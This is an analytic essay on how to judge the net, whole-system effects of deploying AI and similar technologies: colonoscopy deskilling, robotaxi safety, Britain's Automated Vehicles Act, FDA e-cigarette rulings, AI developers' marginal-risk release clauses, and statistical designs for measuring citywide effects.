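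The design of the tool can also matter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Access to an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised their scores on maths practice by 48 percent but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without it, by 17 percent. A version that acted more like a tutor caused less harm. In another trial, with 968 people, participants practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation. AI assistance seems to damage learning most when it replaces practice, and it can help when people still have to do the work.

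### Skills that people no longer need

Some skills can fade without harm. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on software to spot polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They argue that the reallocation is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong.

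They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without the software, and schedule periods of practice with it off. Separate measurement would show whether there is a problem, but scheduled practice is less convincing as a remedy. The Polish doctors already worked without the software in 47 percent of procedures after its introduction, so if their decline was real deskilling, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Practice might work better if doctors also got feedback on what they had missed.

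Whether a skill is still needed depends on how often the machine is absent. Suppose that software adds *a* points to the detection rate when it is on, and that deskilling costs *b* points when it is off, both relative to the rate before the software arrived. If doctors work unaided in a share *u* of procedures, then

> **net change = (1 − *u*) × *a* − *u* × *b***

The gain and the loss cancel when

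> ***u* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)**

The Polish study suggests a *b* of 6, but estimates of *a* vary widely. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with highly experienced doctors, found no benefit. In the 17,604 routine procedures covered by *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, the detection rate was 2.2 points higher with AI (29.5 percent, against 27.3 without). The gain was 8 points (44.7 percent against 36.7) in an analysis of 44 trials cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). It was 12.5 points in the Danish trial discussed earlier, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, and 14.4 points in a trial by Repici and colleagues reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

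| Source of the estimate | Measured gain, in points | Break-even unaided share, if *b* = 6 | The same, if the comparison doctors had already lost 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly experienced doctors | About 0 | 0% | Never worthwhile |
| Routine procedures | 2.2 | 27% | Never worthwhile |
| 44 trials combined | 8.0 | 57% | 25% |
| Danish trial | 12.5 | 68% | 52% |
| Repici and colleagues | 14.4 | 71% | 58% |

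The last column follows from an argument by Budzyń and colleagues. In a typical trial, the same doctors examine some patients with the software and others without it. If using the software has made them worse at working unaided, the trial compares it with a baseline that is too low. A measured gain of 8 points would then consist of a 6-point loss without the software and a real improvement of only 2 points over the old rate, so the break-even share would be 2/(2 + 6), or 25 percent. Zhou points out that this depends on whether the doctors in each trial had used the software before. The column therefore shows a worst case, and nobody has shown that it applies to most of the trials.

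In the study of routine procedures, doctors worked without the software 31 percent of the time. If deskilling lowered their unassisted detection rate by 6 points, the break-even share would be 27 percent, so they would find adenomas in about 0.3 fewer patients per hundred than if the software had never been introduced. With a 2-point drop, they would find them in about 0.9 more. Deskilling poses the greatest risk to hospitals that use the software inconsistently, especially if the software doesn't help much.

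Rare outages hardly matter by comparison. If the software adds 8 points and is off for 1 percent of procedures, a 6-point loss during the outages cancels less than 1 percent of the benefit. But this assumes that the unaided cases are like the others, which is the assumption Bainbridge questioned. If each point of lost performance does *h* times as much harm in the unaided cases, the break-even share becomes

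> ***u* = *a*/(*a* + *h* × *b*)**

With *a* = 8, *b* = 6 and *h* = 100, it falls from 57 to 1.3 percent. There is no obvious reason for a colonoscopy to be more dangerous when the software is down. But an autopilot is most likely to disconnect when something is already wrong, so faded skills can matter in aviation even though pilots seldom need them.

The same reasoning applies to people who ride in robotaxis. By the earlier estimate, replacing a private car with a robotaxi for one mile lowers risk by 0.66 units, where an ordinary driver's risk is 1. Someone who takes robotaxis for 80 percent of their miles and drives the rest would have to become more than 3.5 times as dangerous a driver to cancel the benefit. At 95 percent, they would have to become more than 13 times as dangerous. Faded driving skills are therefore unlikely to outweigh the safety gain on ordinary days, though the margin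 would be smaller if people mostly drove themselves in snow. Someone who never learned to drive would add no danger on a snowy day, but would have to find another way to travel or stay at home.

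## How can the whole-system effect be judged before deployment?

A regulator can test how well a new machine drives or reads scans before anyone uses it. The other parts of the accounting identity can only be forecast: how much people will use the machine, what it will replace and how everyone else will respond. Most safety approvals are made without that forecast, but a few laws and decisions depend on it.

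### Britain's two tests

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* governs which self-driving vehicles may use British roads. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. The vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better with them "than it would otherwise be". The second aim is close to the whole-system effect, because it compares Great Britain with and without the vehicles.

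The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement. The government published a draft in June 2026, and the consultation closed on September 9 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that it would receive the final version in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

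The Department for Transport's consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains how the draft is meant to achieve both aims. Assessors will check that a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, for instance by anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. The department reasons that if individual vehicles behave this way, all of them together will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. It argues that road safety will then improve overall, because careful drivers are safer than average.

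This argument is about risk per mile, so it also depends on an assumption about how many miles are driven. If a robotaxi replaces a private car and drives as large a share of its miles empty as robotaxis do in California, it must be 46 percent safer per mile than the car's driver to keep total injuries from rising. A privately owned self-driving car would have to be 37.5 percent safer if its owner used it for 60 percent more miles, as the Sacramento households with chauffeurs did. Nobody knows whether careful drivers are that much safer than average. A vehicle could therefore meet the careful-driver standard and still add to the country's injuries.

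CIHT, a British body for transport professionals, warned in response to a related consultation that easier or cheaper travel could lead people to travel further, and that driverless lorries could undermine efforts to move freight onto the railways. One respondent told the department that other drivers might become more aggressive around vehicles that were too cautious.

The department cites Waymo's crash reductions as evidence, and a fleet that safe would probably pass both tests. But the British standard is a minimum, and another company could meet it by a much smaller margin. Under a stricter standard, driving could increase more before total harm rose. The department rejected a stricter standard partly because nobody has defined one, and partly because it would delay vehicles that are expected to save lives. Delay does do harm if the vehicles reduce total harm, but the department still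 has to establish that they do.

It also declined to set a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, some police forces' collision data are unreliable, and collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise. These are good reasons, but they also make it hard to know in advance whether the vehicles will achieve the road-safety aim.

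The Act partly compensates for this by requiring the transport secretary to monitor the vehicles and publish a report every year. According to the draft, the monitoring will cover both aims. The department's summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), includes useful proposals for what to measure, such as the total mileage of self-driving vehicles, the standard of human driving over time, and whether people walk or cycle less because they feel unsafe around the vehicles. To work out the whole-system effect, the department would also need to know how many miles the vehicles drove with passengers and how those passengers would otherwise have travelled.

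Even then, falling casualties would not show that the vehicles had helped. The government wants to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65 percent from the 2022–24 level by 2035, or about 8 percent a year. If other measures achieved most of that, casualties could fall steeply while self-driving vehicles were adding to them. The annual report will need a credible estimate of what would have happened without the vehicles.

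Reactions have differed since the consultation closed. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft on behalf of the transport technology industry. In *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, the London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that American safety results will carry over to London's complex streets and worries about congestion and bus delays.

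London has some power to act on such doubts, because the government can't permit a driverless passenger service there without the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The committee wants the authority to judge applications against the mayor's transport strategy, which covers public transport, walking and cycling as well as road danger. Those assessments would be a good time to ask what the robotaxis would replace, especially since the alternative in London is often a bus or the Underground.

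### Who starts and who quits?

American tobacco law is more explicit about behaviour. Before a company can sell a new tobacco product, including an e-cigarette, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find it "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to ECigarette Regulation* explains that the agency must consider both users and non-users, and weigh how likely existing users are to quit against how likely other people are to start. The FDA can therefore reject an e-cigarette even if it is much less harmful than a cigarette.

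Suppose that vaping does a fraction *v* of the harm of smoking. Each smoker who switches completely avoids 1 − *v*, and each non-smoker who starts vaping adds *v*. The harm from new users cancels the benefit when

> **starters per switcher = (1 − *v*)/*v***

If vaping were a tenth as harmful as smoking, nine nonsmokers who started vaping would add as much harm as one smoker would avoid by switching to it. But if one in five of those new vapers went on to smoke instead, their average harm would rise from 0.1 to 0.28 of a smoker's, and about three of them would be enough to cancel the benefit of one smoker switching. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the FDA can't decide based on the product's toxicity alone.

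The agency turned down many flavoured e-cigarettes because it believed flavours lead young people to start using them. A lower court called its refusals arbitrary, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in April 2025, according to Network for Public Health Law's *FDA v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*. Smokers could already buy tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, so the maker of another flavour had to show that it helped more adults quit or cut down on smoking than tobacco flavour did, which two companies did for menthol.

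In May 2026 the FDA authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time, from a company called Glas. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) describes the agency's memo on the decision. In a three-month study, smokers who tried Glas's products were much more likely to switch completely, but those using mango or blueberry did not differ significantly from those using a tobacco flavour. The FDA decided that Glas didn't need to show an additional benefit for adults because young people were unlikely to use the product, which its owner has to unlock.

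This reasoning fits the formula, because a flavour that attracts no additional starters needs no additional switchers to justify it. But the reasoning depends heavily on the forecast that the lock will keep young people out. If that forecast is wrong, the flavours will have caused harm with no demonstrated benefit to offset it.

The dispute over how much proof the agency can demand has continued. In August 2026 an appeals court overturned its refusals of more than 1.2 million flavoured products, ruling that the agency had unlawfully imposed a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban" (Anderson (2026), in *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*).

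### Would families drive instead of flying?

In 2005 the Federal Aviation Administration declined to require child seats on planes for children under two, who can fly on a parent's lap without a ticket. A child seat would protect the child in some crashes, but the parents would have to buy another ticket. The agency argued that some families would drive instead, which is far more dangerous.

The paediatrician Thomas Newman and colleagues had estimated the size of this effect in 2003. They calculated that requiring child seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in American air crashes. If more than about 5 to 10 percent of the families drove instead, the extra road deaths would outnumber the deaths prevented. The threshold depended partly on how far they drove.

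Road deaths rise in proportion to the number of families who switch to driving, so we can turn the threshold into an offset share. If 3 percent of families switched, the rule would lose 30 to 60 percent of its benefit. If 20 percent switched, the offset share would be 200 to 400 percent, and the rule would cause 0.4 to 1.2 additional deaths a year. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and had recommended the requirement, disputed the agency's view that the requirement would lead families to drive.

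The rule would have been hard to justify even if no family had switched to driving. Newman and colleagues estimated that it would cost about $6.4 million per death prevented for each dollar it added to the price of a child's round trip, or about $1.3 billion if a seat cost $200. But the argument about driving is stronger in one respect, because it implies that the rule could kill more children than it saved. Even someone willing to pay any amount to save a child's life would then have reason to oppose it.

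### Should we wait for a safer machine?

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed as a general principle that authorities should license automated vehicles only if the vehicles are expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". This is a weaker test than Britain's road-safety aim, because it compares automated vehicles with human drivers even where the vehicles would replace trains. The commission also recognised that keeping a safer vehicle off the road does harm, and suggested that introducing one might be ethically required.

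In the same year, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate how many lives would be lost by waiting for automated cars to become much safer than human drivers. They used RAND's model of automated vehicle safety to compare a policy that allowed the cars onto the road once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They varied how quickly the cars would improve, how quickly people would adopt them, and how driving and the safety of ordinary cars would change. The early policy saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

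No driverless taxi service was open to the public at the time, so all of this was guesswork. Waymo's cars have since passed the 75 percent mark for injury crashes on surface streets, so the choice Kalra and Groves described no longer applies to Waymo, though it could still apply to newer competitors.

RAND's model doesn't predict how much more people would travel because the cars were cheap or convenient. If the cars are 10 percent safer, the break-even formula shows that about 11 percent more driving would cancel the benefit.

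Even so, early deployment may still be justified, as an invented example shows. Suppose self-driving cars replace human drivers for a fifth of a country's driving, in which those drivers would have killed 200 people a year. If the cars are 10 percent safer per mile but drive 15 percent more miles, they kill 207, so early deployment causes 7 more deaths a year, or 70 over ten years. But if the experience gained in those years makes a car that is 75 percent safer available two years sooner, the better car prevents about 142 deaths in each of those two years, even with the additional miles. Early deployment then causes 70 deaths and prevents 285. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much early deployment really improves the cars, and on whether the public will tolerate them for long enough.

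### Harms that a human would have avoided

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost that tolerance in 2023. According to *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025), a study that September found that Cruise's cars in San Francisco had far fewer accidents than human ride-hailing drivers and were at fault in 94 percent fewer. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, but then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors took the cars off the road everywhere. About a year later, it stopped investing in robotaxis.

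Lehner and Yeo call such an event a *counterfactual miss*, a bad outcome that would not have happened if a human had made the decision. They argue that one such miss outweighed the statistics, but that only partly explains Cruise's failure. California's regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. Cruise might have survived if it had been open about the dragging, though General Motors blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition when it gave up on robotaxis.

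The general argument doesn't depend on Cruise, though. Lehner and Yeo illustrate it with a clinic where radiologists use AI to look for cancer. With AI, the radiologists find 80 percent of cancers instead of 72.5 percent, and they also raise fewer false alarms. But the AI sometimes leads them to get a case wrong that they would have got right alone. Their invented figures work out as follows for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer:

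| What the AI changes | Cases | Chance that somebody notices | Value to the clinic if noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cancer found that the radiologist would have missed | 25 | 1% | +5 |
| A cancer missed that the radiologist would have found | 10 | 80% | −30 |
| A false alarm avoided | 90 | 1% | +5 |
| A false alarm caused | 70 | 10% | −2 |

This result comes from the difference in how often people notice each kind of case. A missed cancer usually leads to a review, which may conclude that the radiologist would have seen it without the AI. Nobody reviews a correct diagnosis to check whether the radiologist needed the AI to make it. The clinic therefore learns of 8 of the 10 cancers missed because of the AI, but on average only 0.25 of the 25 found because of it.

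On the scale that Lehner and Yeo use, AI raises the value per patient from 0.18 to 0.40 if we count only whether diagnoses are right or wrong. The noticed cases then reduce the value to the clinic by about 0.25, mainly through blame and lawsuits, which leaves 0.15. This is less than the original 0.18, so the clinic would be better off without the AI, although its patients would be worse off.

This conclusion is easily reversed. If 70 percent of the cancers missed because of the AI came to light instead of 80, the clinic would come out slightly ahead. The same would happen if the clinic noticed 6 percent of the AI's successes instead of 1 percent, as long as each success still counted as much. A hospital could notice more successes by reviewing a random sample of correct diagnoses along with the mistakes. Before deploying a system, it could also compare the AI's errors with those of its own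 doctors and explain publicly that it expects some new kinds of mistake.

Reacting strongly to one strange accident can also be reasonable, because a mistake that no human would make can reveal a fault in the whole fleet that past crash statistics don't yet reflect. Cruise, for example, recalled 950 cars to change what they did after a collision. But once engineers have fixed such a fault, keeping the cars off the road makes less sense if people will go back to something more dangerous.

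### When a rival changes the baseline

Companies that develop general-purpose AI often judge a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. If anyone can download a model that helps with hacking, withholding an equally capable one prevents little harm. This comparison is right for a single decision if nobody else's decisions depend on it, but it also lets one company's dangerous release justify the next company's.

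Some companies wrote this reasoning into their safety frameworks. OpenAI promised that if it used the April 2025 clause mentioned earlier to relax its requirements, it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause for cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards. Anthropic said it might then lower its own safeguards because it would be adding little to the risk, but that it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

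The objection is that every company can reason this way at once. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. The first release creates 10 units of risk, because it gives criminals a new ability, and each further release adds 1 unit. If every company expects the others to go ahead, each calculates that its own model adds only 1 unit, and all five release. Their estimates add up to 5 units, but the total is 14, and no company has accounted for the other 9. If all five had held back, there would have been no new risk.

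If a clause lets a company relax its safeguards only after a rival has released a dangerous system, one company has to release first and be held responsible for the full 10 units. If an expected release is enough, two companies can each use the other's expected release to justify relaxing their safeguards before either has released anything. A company also has an obvious interest in believing that its rivals will go ahead, and its own preparations may persuade them to do so.

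Requiring companies to wait for an actual release doesn't prevent a slower increase in risk. Suppose companies accept any new model that is at most 5 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous one available. Each release passes, but after 20 of them the risk could be 2.65 times as high as at the start. To catch this, a company would also have to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

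## How can the whole-system effect be measured after deployment?

Comparing people who ride in a city's robotaxis with people who don't won't measure the whole-system effect, for two reasons. Riders already differ from non-riders, perhaps because they are younger or go out more at night. The robotaxis also change what happens to non-riders, for instance by slowing traffic or blocking an ambulance. Statisticians call this second problem *interference*, which means that one person's treatment changes another person's outcome.

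Drawing lots to decide who may ride would solve the first problem but not the second. Suppose that traffic injures 10 in every 10,000 residents a year before the robotaxis arrive. A tenth of the residents, chosen by lot, then use them, and their injury rate falls to 6. But other drivers react badly to the cars, and everyone else's rate rises to 11. Comparing the two groups suggests that robotaxis prevent 5 injuries per 10,000 riders, but the riders' rate fell by only 4, and the rest of the gap is the increase among everyone else. Because non-riders outnumber riders nine to one, the rate for the whole city rises from 10 to 10.5.

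To measure the whole-system effect, we need two totals for the whole city: *Y*(*a*), the harm when the machine has a share *a* of some activity, and *Y*(0), the harm without it. In a city with robotaxis, we can observe *Y*(*a*) but never *Y*(0), so we have to estimate *Y*(0) from other data. The same is true of a hospital that uses AI software, because the software may change how doctors work even when it is off, as it perhaps did in Poland.

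### Randomising whole cities or hospitals

The most reliable way to estimate *Y*(0) is to choose at random which whole groups, or *clusters*, get the AI. The clusters might be cities or hospitals. The AI's effects on non-users then occur within the clusters that have it, and the other clusters show what would have happened without it. This works if the clusters don't affect each other and there are enough of them for chance differences to average out. Neighbourhoods would be poor clusters for robotaxis, because traffic crosses their borders. Hospitals are better separated, though doctors sometimes work at more than one. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised individual women, so it couldn't detect a change in skill among radiologists who read scans from both groups.

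A cluster trial gives the total effect but doesn't show who gained and who lost. Researchers can find that out by also varying the share of people treated within each cluster. Crépon and colleagues did this in a 2013 study of a French programme that helped educated young people find jobs. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets to have 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of its eligible jobseekers offered the programme, then randomly chose which jobseekers would get the offer.

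After eight months, jobseekers in the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those outside it in the same places. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference, and the programme would have looked like a success. But jobseekers outside the programme did worse in areas that had it than in areas that didn't, especially where jobs were scarce, which suggests that some of the participants' gains came from taking jobs the others would have got. The gains also faded over time, and the researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

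A regulator could do something similar for robotaxis by randomly setting the maximum fleet size in each city. Nobody seems to have tried this. Companies choose the cities themselves, and robotaxis still operate in so few cities that a handful of unusual ones could determine the result.

### Staggered launches and comparison cities

It is easier to persuade a company to randomise the order in which cities get a service than to leave some cities out. In such a *stepped rollout*, researchers compare the cities that have the service with those still waiting for it. The design works if nobody changes their behaviour in anticipation and researchers allow for effects that build up over time.

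An effect that builds up over time can even make a helpful service look harmful. Suppose a service cuts crashes by 1 percent in its first year in a city and by 3 percent in its second, and city A starts a year before city B. In B's first year, its crashes fall by 1 percent while A's fall by another 2. If researchers use A as the comparison, the service appears to have raised crashes in B by 1 percent.

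Without a lottery, the order of rollout is also unlikely to be random. Uber generally entered larger cities first. *VancUber* (Cairncross, Hall and Palsson, 2024) reports that the standard Uber or Lyft service reached 46 of the 50 largest metropolitan areas in the United States and Canada within 22 months. Anyone using the cities still without it in 2015 to estimate its effect would have to compare New York and Los Angeles with places like Buffalo and Iowa City.

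The usual method in such cases is *difference-in-differences*. Researchers take the change in a city that got the service and subtract the change over the same period in a city that didn't. One city may be more dangerous than the other, but the method assumes that the two would have followed parallel trends without the service, and that the service didn't affect the comparison city.

New York's congestion charge shows how the second assumption can fail. Since January 2025, drivers have paid to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) compares traffic on three stretches of road inside the zone with traffic further north in Manhattan. Average hourly traffic fell 15 percent inside the zone, from 1,447 vehicles to 1,230, and rose 4 percent further north. The difference-in-differences estimate is that the charge cut traffic inside the zone by about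 18 percent. But if traffic rose further north because drivers were avoiding the charge, the method counts that side effect as an extra reduction inside the zone. The study also had too few stretches of road inside the zone to establish statistically even a fall this large.

Estimates can depend heavily on the choice of comparison city. British Columbia kept ride-hailing out until January 2020, so Vancouver can serve as an example of a large city without it. The ban protected taxi companies and had nothing to do with road safety, so it can't have been a response to changes in crashes, which makes Vancouver more useful as a comparison. Cairncross and colleagues used Vancouver to estimate how Uber had affected public transport use in other cities. They estimated a rise of 4.1 percent when they compared Vancouver with Seattle, a rise of 1.8 percent with Toronto, and a fall of 3.8 percent with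 Portland.

To avoid choosing a comparison city by hand, they used *synthetic control*, in which a computer finds the weighted mix of cities that best matches the city of interest before the service arrived. For road deaths, the best match for Vancouver was 84 percent St. Paul and 16 percent Boston. The method assumes that a mix that tracked the city in the past would have continued to do so. It fails if the match was poor to begin with, or if the policy also affects the cities in the mix.

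The match for deaths was fairly poor, and the estimated effect of ride-hailing on deaths ranged from a fall of 31 percent to a rise of 199 percent. The highest estimate for a single year, a 92 percent rise in 2017, was statistically significant, but Cairncross and colleagues rightly didn't believe it. When data are this noisy, an estimate has to be greatly exaggerated to pass a significance test. In September 2018, Uber and Lyft accounted for 5.6 percent of the miles driven in the core counties of six large American cities. With that share of driving, a ride-hailing mile would have to be more than fifteen times as dangerous as an ordinary one to raise deaths by 92 percent.

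Very large datasets create the opposite problem. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) points out that millions of records make the usual margins of error tiny, even when the design itself would produce an apparent effect by chance. The remedy is to run the same analysis on places that never had the policy. With 100 such *placebo tests*,

> ***p* = (1 + number of placebo effects at least as large as the real one) ÷ 101**

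If the estimated effect is equally large in 20 of these places, *p* is 21/101, or about 21 percent, and the real estimate is no reason to think that the policy did anything.

### Forecasting what would have happened

If a deployment affects a whole region, there may be no unaffected place to compare it with. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* that this is true of New York's congestion charge, because it affects nearly everyone who travels there. They used a general-purpose forecasting model to predict ridership on each bus route and at each subway station from data before the charge, and compared the predictions with actual ridership. They first tested the model on pre-charge data withheld from it, and adjusted its margins of error until its 90 percent ranges contained about 90 percent of the real values.

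By this method, the charge raised subway use by 6.0 percent and bus use by 6.4 percent. The transport authority had reported growth of about 7 and 12 percent, so nearly half of the reported growth in bus use would have happened without the charge. Fewer people travelled into the zone overall, but more of them arrived by subway. Li and colleagues conclude that drivers mostly switched to public transport rather than staying at home.

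Forecasting assumes that old patterns would have continued. Testing the model on earlier data shows how accurate it is under ordinary variation, such as weather and holidays, but not when something new starts at the same time as the change being studied. If many offices had called their staff back in January 2025, the extra passengers would have looked like an effect of the charge. Peltzman's study of car safety rules had the same weakness.

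The method also suits a congestion charge better than robotaxis. The charge began on a single day, and buses carry enough people for a change of a few percent to show within months. Robotaxi fleets grow gradually, so a forecast would have to stay accurate for years. A city also has far fewer injuries than bus passengers, which makes a small change harder to detect.

### Did Uber make the roads safer?

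The closest precedent for robotaxis is ride-hailing, which spread through American cities in the 2010s. Two careful US studies reached opposite conclusions about its effect on road deaths. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020), in *The Cost of Convenience*, found that deaths rose by about 3 percent when ride-hailing arrived. Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, found that Uber reduced road deaths by 4 percent. A later version of their paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), estimates a 5.4 percent reduction in areas where ride-hailing operates.

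| | Barrios and colleagues | Anderson and Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 2,970 towns and cities, of which 1,199 got ride-hailing | 36,780 census tracts with the most Uber use, none in New York or Seattle |
| Period | 2001 to 2016 | 2012 to 2016 |
| Measure of ride-hailing | Date the first service arrived | Number of Uber trips each month |
| All road deaths | Up about 3% | Down 4.0% at 2019 levels of use |
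| Alcohol-related deaths | No fall, perhaps a small rise | Down 6.1% at 2019 levels of use |

Anderson and Davis blame the disagreement on the use of launch dates. Studies that rely on them count a suburb with ten Uber rides a month the same as a downtown with thousands, and Anderson and Davis calculate that launch dates explain less than 3 percent of the variation in actual use. When they tried launch dates themselves, they found no clear effect. They estimated a 0.6 percent rise in all fatal crashes, with a margin of error from a 1.9 percent fall to a 3.2 percent rise, which just about includes the rise that Barrios and colleagues found.

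However, a crude measure doesn't fully explain the conflict. Random errors in who counts as treated usually move an estimate towards zero rather than turn a fall into a rise. Barrios and colleagues also roughly estimated use of the services from Google searches for "Uber" and "Lyft", and deaths still rose with use.

The 4 percent figure applies to Uber use at its 2019 level, but average use over the period in the data was only about 15 percent of that. The implied effect in those years was a fall of roughly 0.6 percent, which no study based on launch dates could have detected. The small scale of ride-hailing at the time also makes a 3 percent rise somewhat harder to believe. Such a rise would be plausible in a city centre where ride-hailing had added several percent to all driving, but less so as an average over more than a thousand places, many of them small.

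Counting trips creates a different problem, because nobody assigned the trips at random. Uber use may have grown fastest in areas that were changing in other ways, such as those where richer residents were moving in. Anderson and Davis checked for this. Uber use had no effect on deaths between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., when few people drive drunk, and the areas where Uber use later became highest generally showed no unusual trend in the years before Uber existed. These are good checks, but they would miss a change that affected only nightlife. The method also subtracts anything that happens in all areas at once. If Uber drivers caused more crashes evenly across the country, for example on their way to and from work, the estimate would miss them.

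Barrios and colleagues let each city follow its own trend in deaths and measured departures from that trend. Without this adjustment, their estimate for alcohol-related deaths changes from a small rise to a fall. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes part of the result depend on extrapolating each city's past trend.

Both studies could also be right about different places. Marginal Revolution cites an estimate by Levitt and Porter that a legally drunk driver is 13 times as dangerous as a sober one. Suppose an Uber driver drives 100 miles, 60 of them with a passenger, and 47 percent of those 60, or about 28 miles, replace travel by car, as in the California survey. If passengers would have driven all 28 miles sober, Uber adds the risk of 100 sober miles and removes the risk of 28. If they would have driven 6 of the 28 drunk, Uber removes the risk of 22 + 6 × 13 = 100 sober miles, so the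 total risk doesn't change. If they would have driven more than 6 drunk, deaths fall.

Ride-hailing should therefore reduce deaths where it replaces driving home from bars and increase them where it replaces taking the train. Barrios and colleagues did find that the rise was concentrated in large cities and in cities where more people had used public transport. Anderson and Davis had no data for New York, where public transport matters most, but one missing city can't account for the whole difference between the two studies. Robotaxis with 80 percent lower risk would add only 20 units of risk over the same 100 miles, so they would reduce total risk even if they replaced no drunk drivers.

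The wider literature doesn't settle the question. Cairncross and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on ride-hailing and describe the average effects as close to zero. For road deaths, though, the estimates range from a fall of 25 percent to a rise of 3 percent. The weighted average is a fall of 5.4 percent, which is larger than either of the disputed effects but not statistically significant. On balance, ride-hailing seems more likely to have reduced deaths than increased them, but no one has measured the size of the effect well.

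Road deaths may also be the wrong total to measure. Lennon, Saenz and Teltser (2024), in *Ridesharing and External-Cause Mortality*, looked at all deaths from external causes among Americans aged 18 to 45. After Uber's standard service arrived, there were about 2 more deaths per 100,000 people in this group each quarter, a rise of roughly 10 percent. The additional deaths were mostly related to alcohol and drugs, possibly because people drink more when they don't have to drive home.

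That would be about 8 additional deaths a year per 100,000 people in this age group. A 4 percent fall in road deaths would save about 0.5 lives a year per 100,000 people of all ages, so if Lennon and colleagues are right, the harm to young adults far outweighs the benefit on the roads. There is good reason for caution, because the study relies on launch dates and the opioid epidemic was spreading at different speeds in different places during the same years. Lennon and colleagues checked for such problems in several ways and think the link is causal, but an effect this large from one taxi app needs stronger evidence.

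### Could a city's crash total show the benefit?

Suppose robotaxis drive 2 percent of a city's miles, crash 80 percent less often per mile than human drivers, and replace human driving mile for mile. They then cut crashes by 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6 percent. If the city normally has 3,000 injury crashes a year, that is 48 fewer. But chance alone makes a count of 3,000 vary by about its square root, 55. The difference between two years' counts varies by more, about 77, because chance affects both counts, so a drop of 48 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

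| Robotaxis' share of miles | Expected fall in crashes | Chance of a statistically significant fall | Chance that crashes rise anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 9% | 27% |
| 5% | 4% | 35% | 6% |
| 10% | 8% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 16% | Over 99% | Practically zero |

If robotaxis drove 2 percent of the city's miles and worked as well as hoped, there would still be a 27 percent chance that crashes would rise. If they had no effect, the chance would be about 50 percent. A rise is therefore only weak evidence against a benefit. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit, we would need about 20 years of data from before the robotaxis arrived and 20 years from after, or a fleet that drove 9 percent of the city's miles.

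The expected fall could be nearly twice as large, about 3 percent, because most crashes involve two vehicles, and when a robotaxi avoids one of these crashes, the other driver does too. That would raise the chance of detecting the fall only to about one in five. But if the fleet's empty miles don't replace anyone's driving, a 1.6 percent fall would shrink to about 0.7 percent.

Weather, the economy and new speed limits also change a city's crash total, and unlike chance variation, their effects don't average out as the number of crashes grows. Adding cities to the comparison reduces the error, but slowly. If similar cities' totals typically drift apart by 5 percent, comparing 20 cities that have robotaxis with 20 that don't gives a margin of error (one standard deviation) of 1.6 percent, the same size as the effect of a 2 percent fleet.

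### What San Francisco and Phoenix show

Streetsblog used citywide totals to argue that Waymo has not made streets safer. Traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27. Streetsblog gives the increase in injuries as 2.6 percent, but it is 0.4 percent. It acknowledges that the change in deaths is not statistically significant, and two counts of that size can easily differ by seven by chance. The year 2023 is also a poor baseline because Waymo and Cruise both had driverless cars in the city by then.

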